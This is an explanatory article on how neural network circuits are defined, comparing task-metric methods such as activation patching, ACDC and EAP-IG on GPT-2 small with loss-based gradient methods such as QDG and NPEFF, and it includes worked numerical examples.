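# What a neural network circuit is defined against: a chosen task metric or the training loss

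## What are the two ways of defining a circuit?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal computations. Circuits are one of its main objects of study. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, defines a circuit as a subgraph, which is a selection of the network's parts and the connections between them that together contribute to some behaviour.

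This definition leaves open how a researcher decides which parts belong. One way is to choose a task and a score for it, then keep the parts that account for the score. These parts form a metric-defined circuit. The other way is to take a large body of ordinary data, without choosing a task, and look for parts that account for the network's loss or output across all of it. These parts are loss-defined components. Papers use the word "circuit" for both. Most of the detailed evidence about either comes from small language models and toy networks, so it is uncertain how much applies to the large models now in use.

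### From text to probabilities

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Each position in the text has a running total, called the residual stream, which each component reads from and adds its output to.

The two main kinds of component are attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. An attention head moves information between positions. For example, it might copy a name from the beginning of a sentence to a position near the end. An MLP layer works on each position separately and transforms what is already there, for instance by adding information about Paris at the words "Eiffel Tower". The hidden units inside an MLP layer are its neurons.

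A network's parameters are the numbers it learns during training and then uses unchanged for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes anew for each input. For example, the matrices in an attention head are made up of parameters, while the list of numbers the head outputs when it processes "Mary" is an activation. Researchers represent the whole calculation as a computational graph, in which the nodes are components and the edges show how information flows between them. One edge might run from a head that detects a repeated name to a later head that uses its output.

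After the last layer, the model computes one raw score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. In a toy vocabulary of three tokens, logits of 3 for "Mary", 0 for "John" and 3 for "the" give probabilities of 48.8%, 2.4% and 48.8%. The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is 3, which makes "Mary" about 20 times as likely as "John", whatever the logit for "the" is.

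Cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If that token was "Mary", the loss here is 0.72. Pretraining adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss over an enormous corpus. KL divergence compares two whole distributions. For every token, it takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, then averages these logarithms using the first distribution's probabilities as weights. It is zero only when the distributions agree.

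Now suppose a researcher removes a head that adds 2 to the logits of both names. The logits become 1, −2 and 3. The probability of "Mary" falls to about 12%, the loss rises from 0.72 to 2.13, and the KL divergence between the old and new outputs is 0.44, but the logit difference is still 3. A researcher scoring by logit difference would therefore leave this head out of the circuit, while loss or KL divergence would give good reason to keep it.

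### Removing and replacing parts

Ablation removes a unit's contribution by setting it to zero, as in the toy example, to its average over some set of inputs, or to another value. Patching is the special case in which the replacement comes from a run on a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of running a model on "The Louvre is in", saving its activations, and writing some of them into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", those activations carry information about the landmark. The prompts form a contrastive pair because they differ only in the feature under study. Components that detect English text or a statement of location do the same thing on both prompts, so patching them has no effect.

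The per-example gradient lists how much the loss on a single example would change per small change in each parameter, without removing anything from the model. If the entry for some parameter is 0.2, then raising that parameter by 0.01 raises the loss on that example by about 0.002. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) use these gradients as a clue to whether a model relies on the same internal module for two predictions, because if it does, the gradients for that module's parameters may well be similar. They call the clue crude and note that grouping predictions this way yields examples of a skill but doesn't explain the mechanism behind it.

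### One sentence, two questions

Consider the text "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". A competent model continues with "Mary".

One way to define a circuit is against a chosen task metric, such as how strongly a model favours "Mary" over "John". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) looked for the attention heads behind this preference in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. The task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Over 100,000 generated sentences, the right name's logit exceeded the wrong name's by 3.56 on average, and it was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time. The model gave the right name an average probability of only 49%, so much of the remaining probability went to tokens that were neither name.

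They worked backwards from the logits and identified 26 heads, whose function they described in three steps. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others steer attention away from "John", and others copy the remaining name. When the researchers replaced the activations of all the other heads with averages, the model kept 87% of its logit difference. This percentage measures faithfulness, which is how well the selected units alone reproduce the model's behaviour under a stated score and ablation.

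Another researcher starts with a corpus and asks which parts of the network lower prediction error across it. The idea behind this approach appears in a conjecture by Michaud and colleagues that predicting text breaks down into many separate skills. A model learns each skill because it reduces the loss, they suggest, and some skills reduce it more than others. One of these skills might handle sentences with a repeated name, but the researcher would learn this only afterwards, by looking at the examples where a given part of the network matters. There may also be no single part that handles such sentences.

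Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, carry out a search of this general kind on a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They split its weight matrices into simple pieces, about 10,000 of which are used, and train the split so that only a few pieces are necessary on any given text. On average, the model needs 205 of them at each token position. The split is trained to match the model's own output rather than the correct next token. If a part of the network reliably made predictions worse, removing it would lower the cross-entropy loss but increase the KL divergence from the model's original output. Loss-defined components can therefore be defined by their effect on prediction error or by their role in reproducing the model's output.

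### Four choices inside a circuit claim

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, use "circuit" for any sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance on a task. They deliberately make the definition depend on the method. They also argue against the common phrase "the IOI circuit", which implies that GPT-2 small contains only one such circuit and that Wang and colleagues found it.

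A claim about a circuit is complete only if it specifies four choices: the units (the kind of part the researcher may select), the inputs, the score, and the reference or ablation. Formal definitions of a task cover some of these. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) define a task as a distribution of inputs together with a single number computed from the logits. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) adds a rule that fixes the correct answer for each prompt, and evaluates a circuit only together with a stated patching setting.

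| Choice | Wang and colleagues | Bushnaq and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Attention heads at particular token positions | Rank-one pieces of weight matrices (each the product of two vectors) |
| Inputs | Sentences from 15 templates | Text from The Pile, a large mixed corpus |
| Score | Logit difference between two names | KL divergence over the whole vocabulary, with penalties for using many pieces |
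| Reference or ablation | Average activations over sentences with three different names | The intact model's own output; unneeded pieces shrink partly or wholly to zero, in many combinations |

The two columns differ in every row.

Even studies that begin from a task use different units. Zhang and colleagues rank whole attention heads and whole MLP matrices, while *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) selects single neurons. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, name no task and select directions in parameter space, each of which may alter many weights at once. Results in different units are hard to compare. Bushnaq and colleagues found that their attention pieces typically span several heads, so a list of heads and a list of pieces could both describe the same computation correctly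 but share no entries. According to *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026), whether two versions of a model appear to share a circuit can also depend on whether the researcher draws each head as one node or gives separate nodes to the inputs that determine where it attends.

Every sentence in the 15 templates exercises the skill under study, but very few sentences in ordinary text do. Suppose that such sentences account for one token in 100,000, and that the relevant parts of the model reduce the loss by 2 on each of those tokens. Those parts then lower the average loss over the corpus by only 0.00002, which a search over the corpus could easily miss. Narrow inputs also have a drawback, because patching results hold only for the distribution of prompts used to obtain them, as Heimersheim and Nanda stress. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability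 of Language Models* (2026) points out that a task such as addition is a human concept, which researchers make concrete only by assembling a dataset, and that the usual averaging over this dataset hides any variety of mechanisms within it.

GPT-2 small may contain a real case that runs in the opposite direction from the toy example. Wang and colleagues found heads that consistently push against the right name, and they speculate that these heads help the model hedge and so avoid a very high loss when it is wrong. If that is right, the same heads lower the logit difference on the name sentences but also reduce the loss.

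The choice of ablation partly determines what the task is. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain this with the name sentences in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Ablating with averages over similar sentences preserves whatever all those sentences share, including the information that a name should come next, while ablating with zeros destroys that information. A circuit found with zero ablation must therefore include the parts of the model that cause it to produce a name at all, whereas a circuit found with averages needs only the parts that pick the right name.

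They also demonstrate the point on a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a known program. The program computes, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection in the network carries only information about position, which is identical for every input. Patching that connection from another input changes nothing, so it is not in the circuit under patching, but setting it to zero removes the position information, so it is in the circuit under zero ablation. Three automatic search methods had appeared to make mistakes on this network because earlier researchers compared their results with the zero-ablation answer, although the methods used patching. When compared with the patching answer, and with all three working on individual connections, they made no mistakes. Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts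 is undefined until someone specifies the ablation and the metric. A compiled network is very different from a trained language model, but because its algorithm is known, uncertainty about the algorithm cannot explain the disagreement.

Methods without a named task still require this choice. Chrisman and colleagues measure how parameter changes move an output towards or away from a reference output. They considered three references: a uniform output, the average output, and the output on another randomly selected input. They chose the last as the least biased, and report that all three seemed to give reasonable results in early trials on toy models, though they did not test this rigorously.

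If a search over a whole corpus finds nothing resembling the heads that copy "Mary", the cause could be the score, the rarity of such sentences in the corpus, the use of weight pieces instead of heads, or ablating with zeros instead of averages. Studies that all start from a task are also hard to compare. Miller and colleagues compared seven of them and found that no two used the same ablation procedure. To isolate the effect of the score, a researcher would have to keep the units, inputs and ablation fixed and change only the score.

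## How does a chosen metric pick out a circuit?

Most metric-defined circuits come from the same basic procedure. A researcher writes contrastive pairs of prompts, chooses a score, and patches each unit to measure how far the score moves. The researcher then keeps the units with large effects and tests whether those units alone reproduce the behaviour. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) described a version of this workflow based on several earlier studies and automated the patching. Before that, researchers did most of it by hand, as Wang and colleagues did for the name sentences in GPT-2 small.

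### Choosing the prompts and the score

The clean prompt in each pair brings out the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt changes the right answer or removes the information that the answer depends on. In prompts like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, replaced the second mention of the repeated name with the other name. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, replaced it with a third name, and Wang and colleagues replaced all the names with unrelated ones. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, each kind of change traces something different.

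| Names in the corrupted prompt | Effect on the answer | What patching traces |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | The right answer becomes "John" | The value and position of the right name |
| Mary and John … Sally | "Mary" and "John" become about equally likely | Whether a name is repeated at all |
| Alice and Bob … Carol | Neither original name appears | All the components relevant to the task |

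The choice of which names to change affects which heads a researcher finds. When Zhang and Nanda changed the repeated name, they detected at most one of the model's three main name-copying heads. When they changed the two earlier names instead, they found all three with almost every variant of their method.

The usual score for this task is the logit difference, which is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", with the same two tokens used on both prompts. With the first kind of corruption, Zhang and colleagues expect a working circuit to give a positive value on the clean prompt and a negative one on the corrupted prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer this score partly because each component adds its output to the residual stream, so the components' contributions to the logits also roughly add up. Contributions to probabilities don't, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability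 by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

### Measuring a single patch

The researcher writes one unit's activation from the clean run into the corrupted run. The recovery score measures how much of the gap between the two runs this closes:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt, −1 on the corrupted prompt and 1 after the patch, recovery is (1 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5, so the patch has restored half of the behaviour. Recovery is 0 if the patch leaves the logit difference unchanged and 1 if it restores the clean value. It is negative if the patch moves the model further towards "John", and it can also be greater than 1.

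A positive score doesn't always mean that the unit carries the right information. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch can raise the logit difference just by damaging the model, because the corrupted run starts strongly in favour of the wrong answer. In the example, a patch that left the two names equally likely would bring the logit difference to 0 and score 0.25. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest also checking the individual logits.

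Researchers also patch in the other direction, putting corrupted activations into the clean run to see whether this disrupts the behaviour. The two directions can identify different units. Suppose the model needs two heads to produce the behaviour. Restoring only one in the corrupted run has no effect because the other is still corrupted, but corrupting either one in the clean run disrupts the behaviour. If either head is enough by itself, restoring one repairs the behaviour, while corrupting one has no effect. Restoring therefore tests whether a unit is sufficient, and corrupting tests whether it is necessary, given the state of the rest of the model.

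### What the contrast removes

If a unit has the same activation on both prompts, patching it leaves the corrupted run unchanged, so recovery is exactly zero. This holds for every score, however much the model depends on the unit.

To study such a unit, a researcher needs a different pair of prompts between which its activation changes. For example, patching between prompts about two landmarks misses the components that determine which fact about a landmark the model recalls. To find those components, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest keeping the landmark the same and asking for its city in one prompt and its country in the other.

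The logit difference also excludes units such as a head that raises the logits of all names equally, even if the head's output changes between the prompts. Zhang and Nanda regard this as an advantage, because such a head matters to the model but doesn't help it choose between two names. For a researcher who wanted to explain why the model produces a name at all, it would be a flaw.

### How researchers found the 26 heads

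Wang and colleagues ran the model on the original sentences and inserted activations from sentences with three unrelated names to see which replacements broke the behavior. Ordinary patching of a head affects every later component that uses its output, so it can't distinguish a head that contributes directly to the answer from one that only supplies information to other heads. They therefore used path patching, which sends the replaced output to a chosen target, such as the logits, only along routes that don't pass through other attention heads.

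They first measured how heads directly affect the logits. At the last position of the sentence, only a few heads had a large direct effect. Replacing the outputs of heads 9.6 (layer 9, head 6, counting from zero), 9.9 and 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference. Replacing the outputs of 10.7 and 11.10 raised it, so these two heads normally lower the right name's logit relative to the wrong name's.

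Wang and colleagues then examined what the first three heads do. On average, the heads placed 59% of their attention on the right name. A separate test measured what each head would write if it attended fully to a name. That name was among the head's top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues called these heads name movers. They then looked for heads that affect the name movers and found four earlier ones that steer the name movers' attention away from the repeated name. Repeating the search for heads that affect those four led them to the heads that detect the repetition.

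Removing all three name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Wang and colleagues added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, although they do not normally do the copying. The circuit's 26 heads are therefore 3 name movers, 4 heads that steer them, 8 backups, 2 heads that lower the right name's logit, and 9 heads that detect the repeated name or help detect it.

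The 26-head circuit's logit difference falls 0.46 short of the full model's, which gives it 87% faithfulness. A smaller circuit with no backup or negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model, so it would be the better choice on faithfulness alone. The researchers preferred the larger circuit because they also tested for completeness, meaning that a circuit contains everything the model uses. If it does, removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model should leave them with similar scores. The smaller circuit failed this test when the researchers removed whole classes of heads. The 26-head circuit passed, but a search for the worst case found removals that left it and the model 3.09 apart, almost as much as the original logit difference.

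All of these experiments left the MLP layers intact. The model can't do the task at all without the MLPs after the first layer, so the 26 heads can't do it by themselves.

### Why probability missed a head

Zhang and Nanda repeated part of this search with the same model, heads and prompts, but varied the score. They inserted each head's clean output into the corrupted run, averaged the effect over 500 prompts, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. They detected both heads that push against the right name, 10.7 and 11.10, when the score was the logit difference, but only 10.7 when it was the probability of the right name.

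This happens because probabilities can't fall below zero. Putting a negative head's clean output into the corrupted run makes "Mary" less likely, but the model already gives "Mary" an average probability of only 0.03 in that run, so no head can have an average effect below −0.03. The detection threshold was −0.027, so a head had to remove at least nine-tenths of the remaining probability to be detected. Head 11.10 scored −0.022 and was missed. The logit difference has no such floor, so it can fall from −1 to −3 as easily as from 3 to 1.

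They checked this explanation by varying the corruption. When they used three unrelated names, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005, and measuring probability revealed neither negative head, while measuring the logit difference still could. When they instead added random noise to the model's representation of the repeated name, the probability was 0.13, which left it more room to fall, and measuring it revealed both heads. Whether head 11.10 belongs to the circuit therefore depends on the metric.

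### Automatic pruning and the case for KL divergence

Conmy and colleagues replaced the manual search with an algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which usually selects edges rather than whole heads. It starts with the full computational graph and works back from the output. At each node, it takes the incoming edges one at a time, replaces the activation on the edge with its value from the corrupted prompt, and measures the KL divergence between the full model's output and the reduced graph's. If the divergence rises by less than a fixed threshold, ACDC leaves the edge out for the rest of the search. Otherwise, it restores the edge.

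Suppose the threshold is 0.05 and the current graph has a divergence of 0.20. ACDC discards an edge if removing it increases the divergence to 0.22, and keeps an edge if removing it would increase the divergence to 0.30. The search is greedy, meaning it never reconsiders a discarded edge. If either of two edges would be enough by itself to keep the divergence low, ACDC discards whichever it tests first and then keeps the other. The order of testing can therefore change the circuit, and Conmy and colleagues report one task on which it affected their results.

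One test case for ACDC was a task in which GPT-2 small completes sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and an earlier manual study had found all 68. The agreement is encouraging, but the manual study is an imperfect standard because people can include unnecessary edges or overlook important ones.

Conmy and colleagues also tried using the logit difference in ACDC, but a reduced graph can have a larger logit difference than the full model, for example because it has lost the heads that lower the right name's logit. During one run of an early version that maximised the logit difference, the reduced graph's value ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, compared with about 3.55 for the full model.

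Requiring the graph to match the full model's value instead doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an edge adds 0.5 to the logit difference. If the graph's logit difference is 4.5, removing the edge lowers it to 4.0, which is closer to the full model's value, so the algorithm discards the edge. If the logit difference is 3.0, removing the edge lowers it to 2.5, which is further away, and a strict enough threshold would keep the edge. Whether the edge is in the circuit then depends on which edges the algorithm removed earlier. KL divergence avoids this because it is lowest when the graph's output matches the full model's exactly, so a reduced graph cannot do better than the full model.

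Conmy and colleagues measured how well ACDC recovered the edges in published circuits, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On the name task, ACDC scored 0.87 with KL divergence and 0.59 with the logit difference. On the years task, it scored 0.85 with KL divergence and 0.46 with a difference in probabilities. But a gradient-based method did slightly better on the name task with the logit difference (0.84) than with KL divergence (0.79), so at least part of KL divergence's advantage is specific to ACDC.

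KL divergence has problems of its own. With it, ACDC recovered the negative heads only when the threshold was very small, although with the logit difference it didn't recover them at all. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that KL divergence also responds to many changes in the output that have nothing to do with the task. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of circuits of the same size found by the same method. In one set of comparisons, KL divergence gave the worse circuit the better score in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) notes that rounding can turn very small probabilities into zeros and so make the divergence infinite, as happened with the model Pythia-160M.

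### Estimating patches with gradients

ACDC needs a run of the model for each edge that it tests, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates the effect of every patch at once by treating the score as a straight line around the clean run:

estimated change in score = (corrupted activation − clean activation) · (gradient of the score)

The gradient here measures how much the score changes per small change in an activation, not in a parameter. An activation is usually a list of numbers, so the dot means multiplying the change in the activation by the gradient entry by entry and adding the results. If an activation is a single number that falls from 2.0 to 1.5, and the gradient is 0.4, the estimate is −0.5 × 0.4 = −0.2. If the activation is the same on both prompts, the estimate is zero, which matches the result of real patching. The method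 needs one run on each prompt to get the activations and one backward pass to compute all the gradients.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied this to edges. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), averages the estimates over many prompt pairs and keeps the edges with the largest absolute values. It recovered published circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. Yet on a small model that completes Python documentation, the individual estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the effects of real patches. A method can evidently rank the important edges well enough to recover a known circuit even when its estimates of their effects are not very accurate.

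EAP's linear approximation also rules out KL divergence as the score. On the clean run, the model's output matches the reference output, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is also zero. EAP would therefore estimate that no edge matters. Under other scores, EAP misses an individual edge in the same way whenever the score is flat at the clean run but would respond to a larger change in that edge.

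Hanna and colleagues addressed this with EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients. They change the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens, in steps from the corrupted prompt's values to the clean prompt's. They compute the gradient at each step and use the average instead of the gradient from the clean run alone. In their experiments, five steps were enough.

To see why averaging helps, suppose a score rises by 1 for each unit of an activation until the activation reaches 2, then stays flat. The activation is 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt, so a real patch lowers the score by 2. EAP uses only the gradient at 4, which is zero, so it estimates no change. If the activation moves evenly along the path, EAP-IG averages the gradients at 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4.0, which are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.4, so the estimated change is −4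 × 0.4 = −1.6. KL divergence also has a non-zero gradient at the mixed inputs, so EAP-IG can use it as a metric.

Hanna and colleagues tested the resulting circuits on six tasks in GPT-2 small, using the recovery formula with the whole circuit's score in place of the patched score. On subject–verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet" followed by "are"), EAP's circuits recovered nothing until they contained 1,000 edges. The other methods did much better, partly because they ranked highly the edge from the input to the first MLP layer, which is necessary for this task. But on the name sentences, both EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at a recovery of about 0.6 with the logit difference, while circuits based on real patching passed 0.8. EAP-IG did not fall behind when it used KL divergence.

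### Current benchmarks and toolkits

Much of the field still builds on the methods from this period. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested EAP, EAP-IG and several alternatives in *MIB*, a benchmark that compares circuit-finding methods. They used the logit difference as the score and found that EAP-IG performed best on average. They acknowledge that no score is perfect and that the score, like the corrupted prompt, defines the task.

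The benchmark also separates two aims that earlier studies often mixed. One is to find the parts of a model that help it do a task, and the other is to find every part that affects its performance on the task, including those that make it worse. For the first aim, the benchmark averages recovery over circuits of many sizes, and higher is better. For the second, it averages the distance between recovery and 1, so a circuit that scores higher than the full model counts against the method.

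*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results from a competition based on this benchmark. For the name task in the model Gemma-2 2B, EAP-IG achieved an average recovery of 3.20, where matching the full model would give 1. On the distance measure, it scored 0.04 for the same task and model, which is close to perfect. The same circuits can't have produced both results, since an average recovery of 3.20 implies an average distance from 1 of at least 2.20. So one method gives very different circuits depending on whether the researcher wants the highest score or the closest match to the full model.

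Several entries in the competition improved on EAP-IG by building on it. One group averaged EAP-IG's edge scores with those from related methods. Another recalculated the scores on resampled data and dropped edges that helped in some samples and hurt in others.

More recently, *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) applied the procedure to three larger models, with 3 to 4 billion parameters, as well as to GPT-2 small. It used EAP-IG and selected the smallest circuit that recovered at least 85% of the logit difference. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* used the logit difference only for tasks whose right and wrong answers are single tokens, and a difference in probabilities for other tasks.

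Circuit discovery algorithms still usually need contrastive pairs, and writing them is an obstacle for anyone with ordinary data. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a software library with 13 discovery algorithms and EAP-IG as the recommended default. Eleven of the algorithms need pairs, and the library can generate the corrupted prompts from templates when a user has only clean ones. The other two need only clean prompts. One of them, IBCircuit, trains a mask that switches off as many units as it can while preserving performance on a task, which the user still has to choose.

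## How do loss gradients on individual examples pick out components?

Several methods let a researcher with no task in mind look for recurring patterns in per-example gradients collected over a large body of text. They rely on an assumption that Michaud and colleagues also make, that if a model uses the same machinery for two examples, the two gradients will point in similar directions in parameter space.

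The usual measure of similarity between two gradients is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose a model has four parameters. The first two belong to a module that continues number sequences, and the last two to a module that closes quotation marks. The loss gradients on two number sequences might be (3, 4, 0, 0) and (4, 3, 0, 0), whose cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. The gradient on a quotation might be (0, 0, 1, 2), which has a cosine of 0 with both. In a real network many computations share parameters, so their gradients rarely separate this cleanly.

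### Why the average gradient is not enough

Training lowers the average loss, so it stops making progress when the average gradient is close to zero. The gradients on individual examples can still be large at that point because they cancel in the average. If a small increase in a parameter lowers the loss on one example by 0.002 and raises it on another by 0.002, the average gradient for that parameter is zero, although the loss on both examples depends on the parameter.

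*OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much individual gradients differ from the average gradient in more than 400 training runs. It divided the total variance of the individual gradients by the squared length of the average gradient. In language models with 22 million to 1 billion parameters, this ratio reached about a million when each token counted as one example. The square root of a million is 1,000, so one token's gradient typically differs from the average by about 1,000 times the average's length. The ratio depends on the learning rate, which changed it by nearly a factor of ten in one comparison, but even a ratio of 100,000 would leave the individual gradients hundreds of times longer than the average. *A Study of Gradient Variance in Deep Learning* (Faghri, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2020) found that the variation increased during training on common benchmarks.

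Not all of this variation comes from distinct skills. An unpredictable word also produces a large gradient, because the model gave it a low probability. The measurements show that the average leaves out a lot of variation between examples, but not that this variation will divide neatly into mechanisms.

### Directions of change and computations

A loss gradient measures how the loss would change if the parameters changed slightly, while ablation measures the effect of removing a unit's contribution. The gradient on a unit's parameters can be large even when ablating the unit has little effect, and the reverse can also happen.

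A unit with an activation of 2 and an output weight of 0 adds 2 × 0 = 0 to the logit of the right token, so removing it changes nothing. But raising the weight by 0.01 would raise the logit by 0.02, so the gradient for that weight isn't zero. The reverse can happen with an attention head that puts almost all its attention on "Mary". Attention weights come from a softmax, the same formula that turns logits into probabilities, and when one of them is close to 100%, small changes in the underlying scores barely move it. The parameters that set those scores then have almost no gradient, even if the model would fail without the head.

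These methods therefore find a direction of parameter change that affects the loss on many examples at once. This direction may correspond to a computation that the network runs on those examples, but a researcher has to test that separately.

The gradient also depends on how the network stores a function. In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) give the example of ReLU neurons, which pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying such a neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change what the network computes, but it makes the gradient for the incoming weights ten times smaller and the gradient for the outgoing weights ten times larger. The cosine between two examples' gradients can therefore change even though the network's outputs for both examples stay the same.

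Adam and colleagues propose a different measure of similarity between examples. They sample many slightly altered versions of a model, all with low average loss, and check whether the losses on two examples rise and fall together. In a two-layer transformer trained on addition and division modulo 97, the examples separated by operation, and the losses on additions hardly varied with those on divisions. We would expect this if the model handles the two operations with separate parts, but Adam and colleagues don't know enough about the model's internals to confirm that it does. Their measure also only compares examples and doesn't pick out a part of the network.

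### Clustering gradients into skills

Michaud and colleagues call their method Quanta Discovery from Gradients (QDG), where a "quantum" is an indivisible skill or piece of knowledge. QDG takes the gradient of the cross-entropy loss on a single token and scales it to a length of 1, so that gradients are compared by direction alone. Without scaling, the model's confidence would also affect the comparison, because gradients shrink as the model becomes more confident in the right token. The gradient of the loss at that token's logit is its predicted probability minus 1, which is −0.10 at 90% probability and −0.01 at 99%.

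They applied QDG to the smallest Pythia language model, which has 19 million parameters outside its embeddings. They chose 10,000 tokens from The Pile that the model predicted with a loss below 0.1 nats, meaning it gave the correct token a probability above about 90%. They left out the parameters that convert tokens into vectors and vectors into logits, because these might reflect the words themselves more than the processing in between. They also skipped tokens that the model could have copied from a repeated phrase earlier in the text, because such tokens are common and QDG failed to group them together in early trials. They then measured the angle between every pair of gradients and used spectral clustering to divide the tokens into 400 groups.

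Many but not all of the groups made sense to a human reader. Most contained predictions of one token, usually for what looked like the same reason. One of the more persuasive groups contained continuations of number sequences. The tokens were different numbers, so a shared output can't explain why their gradients were alike.

*GradientSpace* (2025) offers some evidence that similar inputs don't fully explain similar gradients. For 500 pairs of sentences given to Llama 2-7B, the similarity of the sentences' embeddings poorly predicted the similarity of their gradients. Gradients therefore contain information that comparing the texts would miss, but this result doesn't show that the information is about the model's mechanism.

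Michaud and colleagues also tested QDG on a problem where they knew the correct clusters. They trained a small network on 500 subtasks. Each subtask was to determine whether three particular input bits contained an odd or even number of ones. Gradients from the same subtask were more alike on average than gradients from different subtasks. But the subtasks' frequencies fell off with rank as a power law with exponent −1.4, while the cluster sizes gave an exponent of about −1.1. Every example used exactly one skill, so this error came from the clustering, not from a false assumption about the data. In Pythia, the clusters gave an exponent of −1.24, where the theory predicted −1.08. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so this is weak support for the theory.

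QDG puts each token in one cluster, so it assumes that each prediction uses a single skill. "The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" describes this assumption as probably unrealistic. When the paper compared Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on a typical token fell at several sizes rather than just one, which suggests that several skills contribute to predicting it. The paper restricted QDG to confident predictions partly because those seemed more likely to depend on one skill. But tokens with almost no loss add little to a model's remaining average loss, most of which comes from tokens that it predicts badly. The clusters therefore describe text the model already predicts well, and give little information about predictions that combine several partly successful skills.

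### Allowing several factors per example

Matena and Raffel (2023), in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, object both to the single cluster and to the single gradient. If a text has several plausible continuations, different parts of the model may support different ones, and the gradient for one token mostly reflects the parts that affect that token. Their method, NPEFF, decomposes a matrix that covers the whole output distribution, called the per-example Fisher matrix:

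F(x) = Σ p(y|x) · g_y g_yᵀ

The sum runs over every possible output y and weights each term by the model's own probability p(y|x), so the calculation doesn't need the correct answer. The vector g_y is the gradient of y's log probability, and g_y g_yᵀ is the matrix of pairwise products of its entries.

The matrix gives the approximate effect of a small parameter change δ on the output, measured by KL divergence:

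KL(before, after) ≈ ½ δᵀ F(x) δ

With a single parameter, F = 4 and δ = 0.1, the divergence is about ½ × 4 × 0.01 = 0.02.

NPEFF then approximates every example's matrix as a weighted sum of shared components:

F(x_i) ≈ Σ W_ij · h_j h_jᵀ, with no negative weights

Each h_j is a direction in parameter space, and W_ij is its weight for example i. An example can have large weights on several components. For a model with billions of parameters, the full matrix would have quintillions of entries, so Matena and Raffel work with compressed versions and reconstruct the directions afterwards.

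Tests of NPEFF on SmolLM2, a language model with 360 million parameters, used datasets for sentiment, topic classification, intent classification and trivia. One trivia component had its largest weights on questions about the year someone died. Human evaluators found a common theme in the top examples of 78% of the topic components and 90% of the trivia components, but in only 3% and 1% of randomly assembled groups.

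To check whether the components captured more than the model's answers, Matena and Raffel counted those whose top 16 examples all had the same correct label but not the same predicted label. Such a component tracks something relevant to the task that the prediction doesn't reveal. On the intent dataset, which has 151 possible labels, 20.5% of NPEFF's components passed this test and none of the gradient clusters did. When they ran the same factorisation on only the gradient of the most likely answer, 1.8% passed. Since the factorisation was the same, the difference comes from the information that a single gradient leaves out. On the sentiment data, which has two possible labels, 15.0% passed with the full matrix and 14.6% with the single gradient. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so the omission could matter even more for ordinary text.

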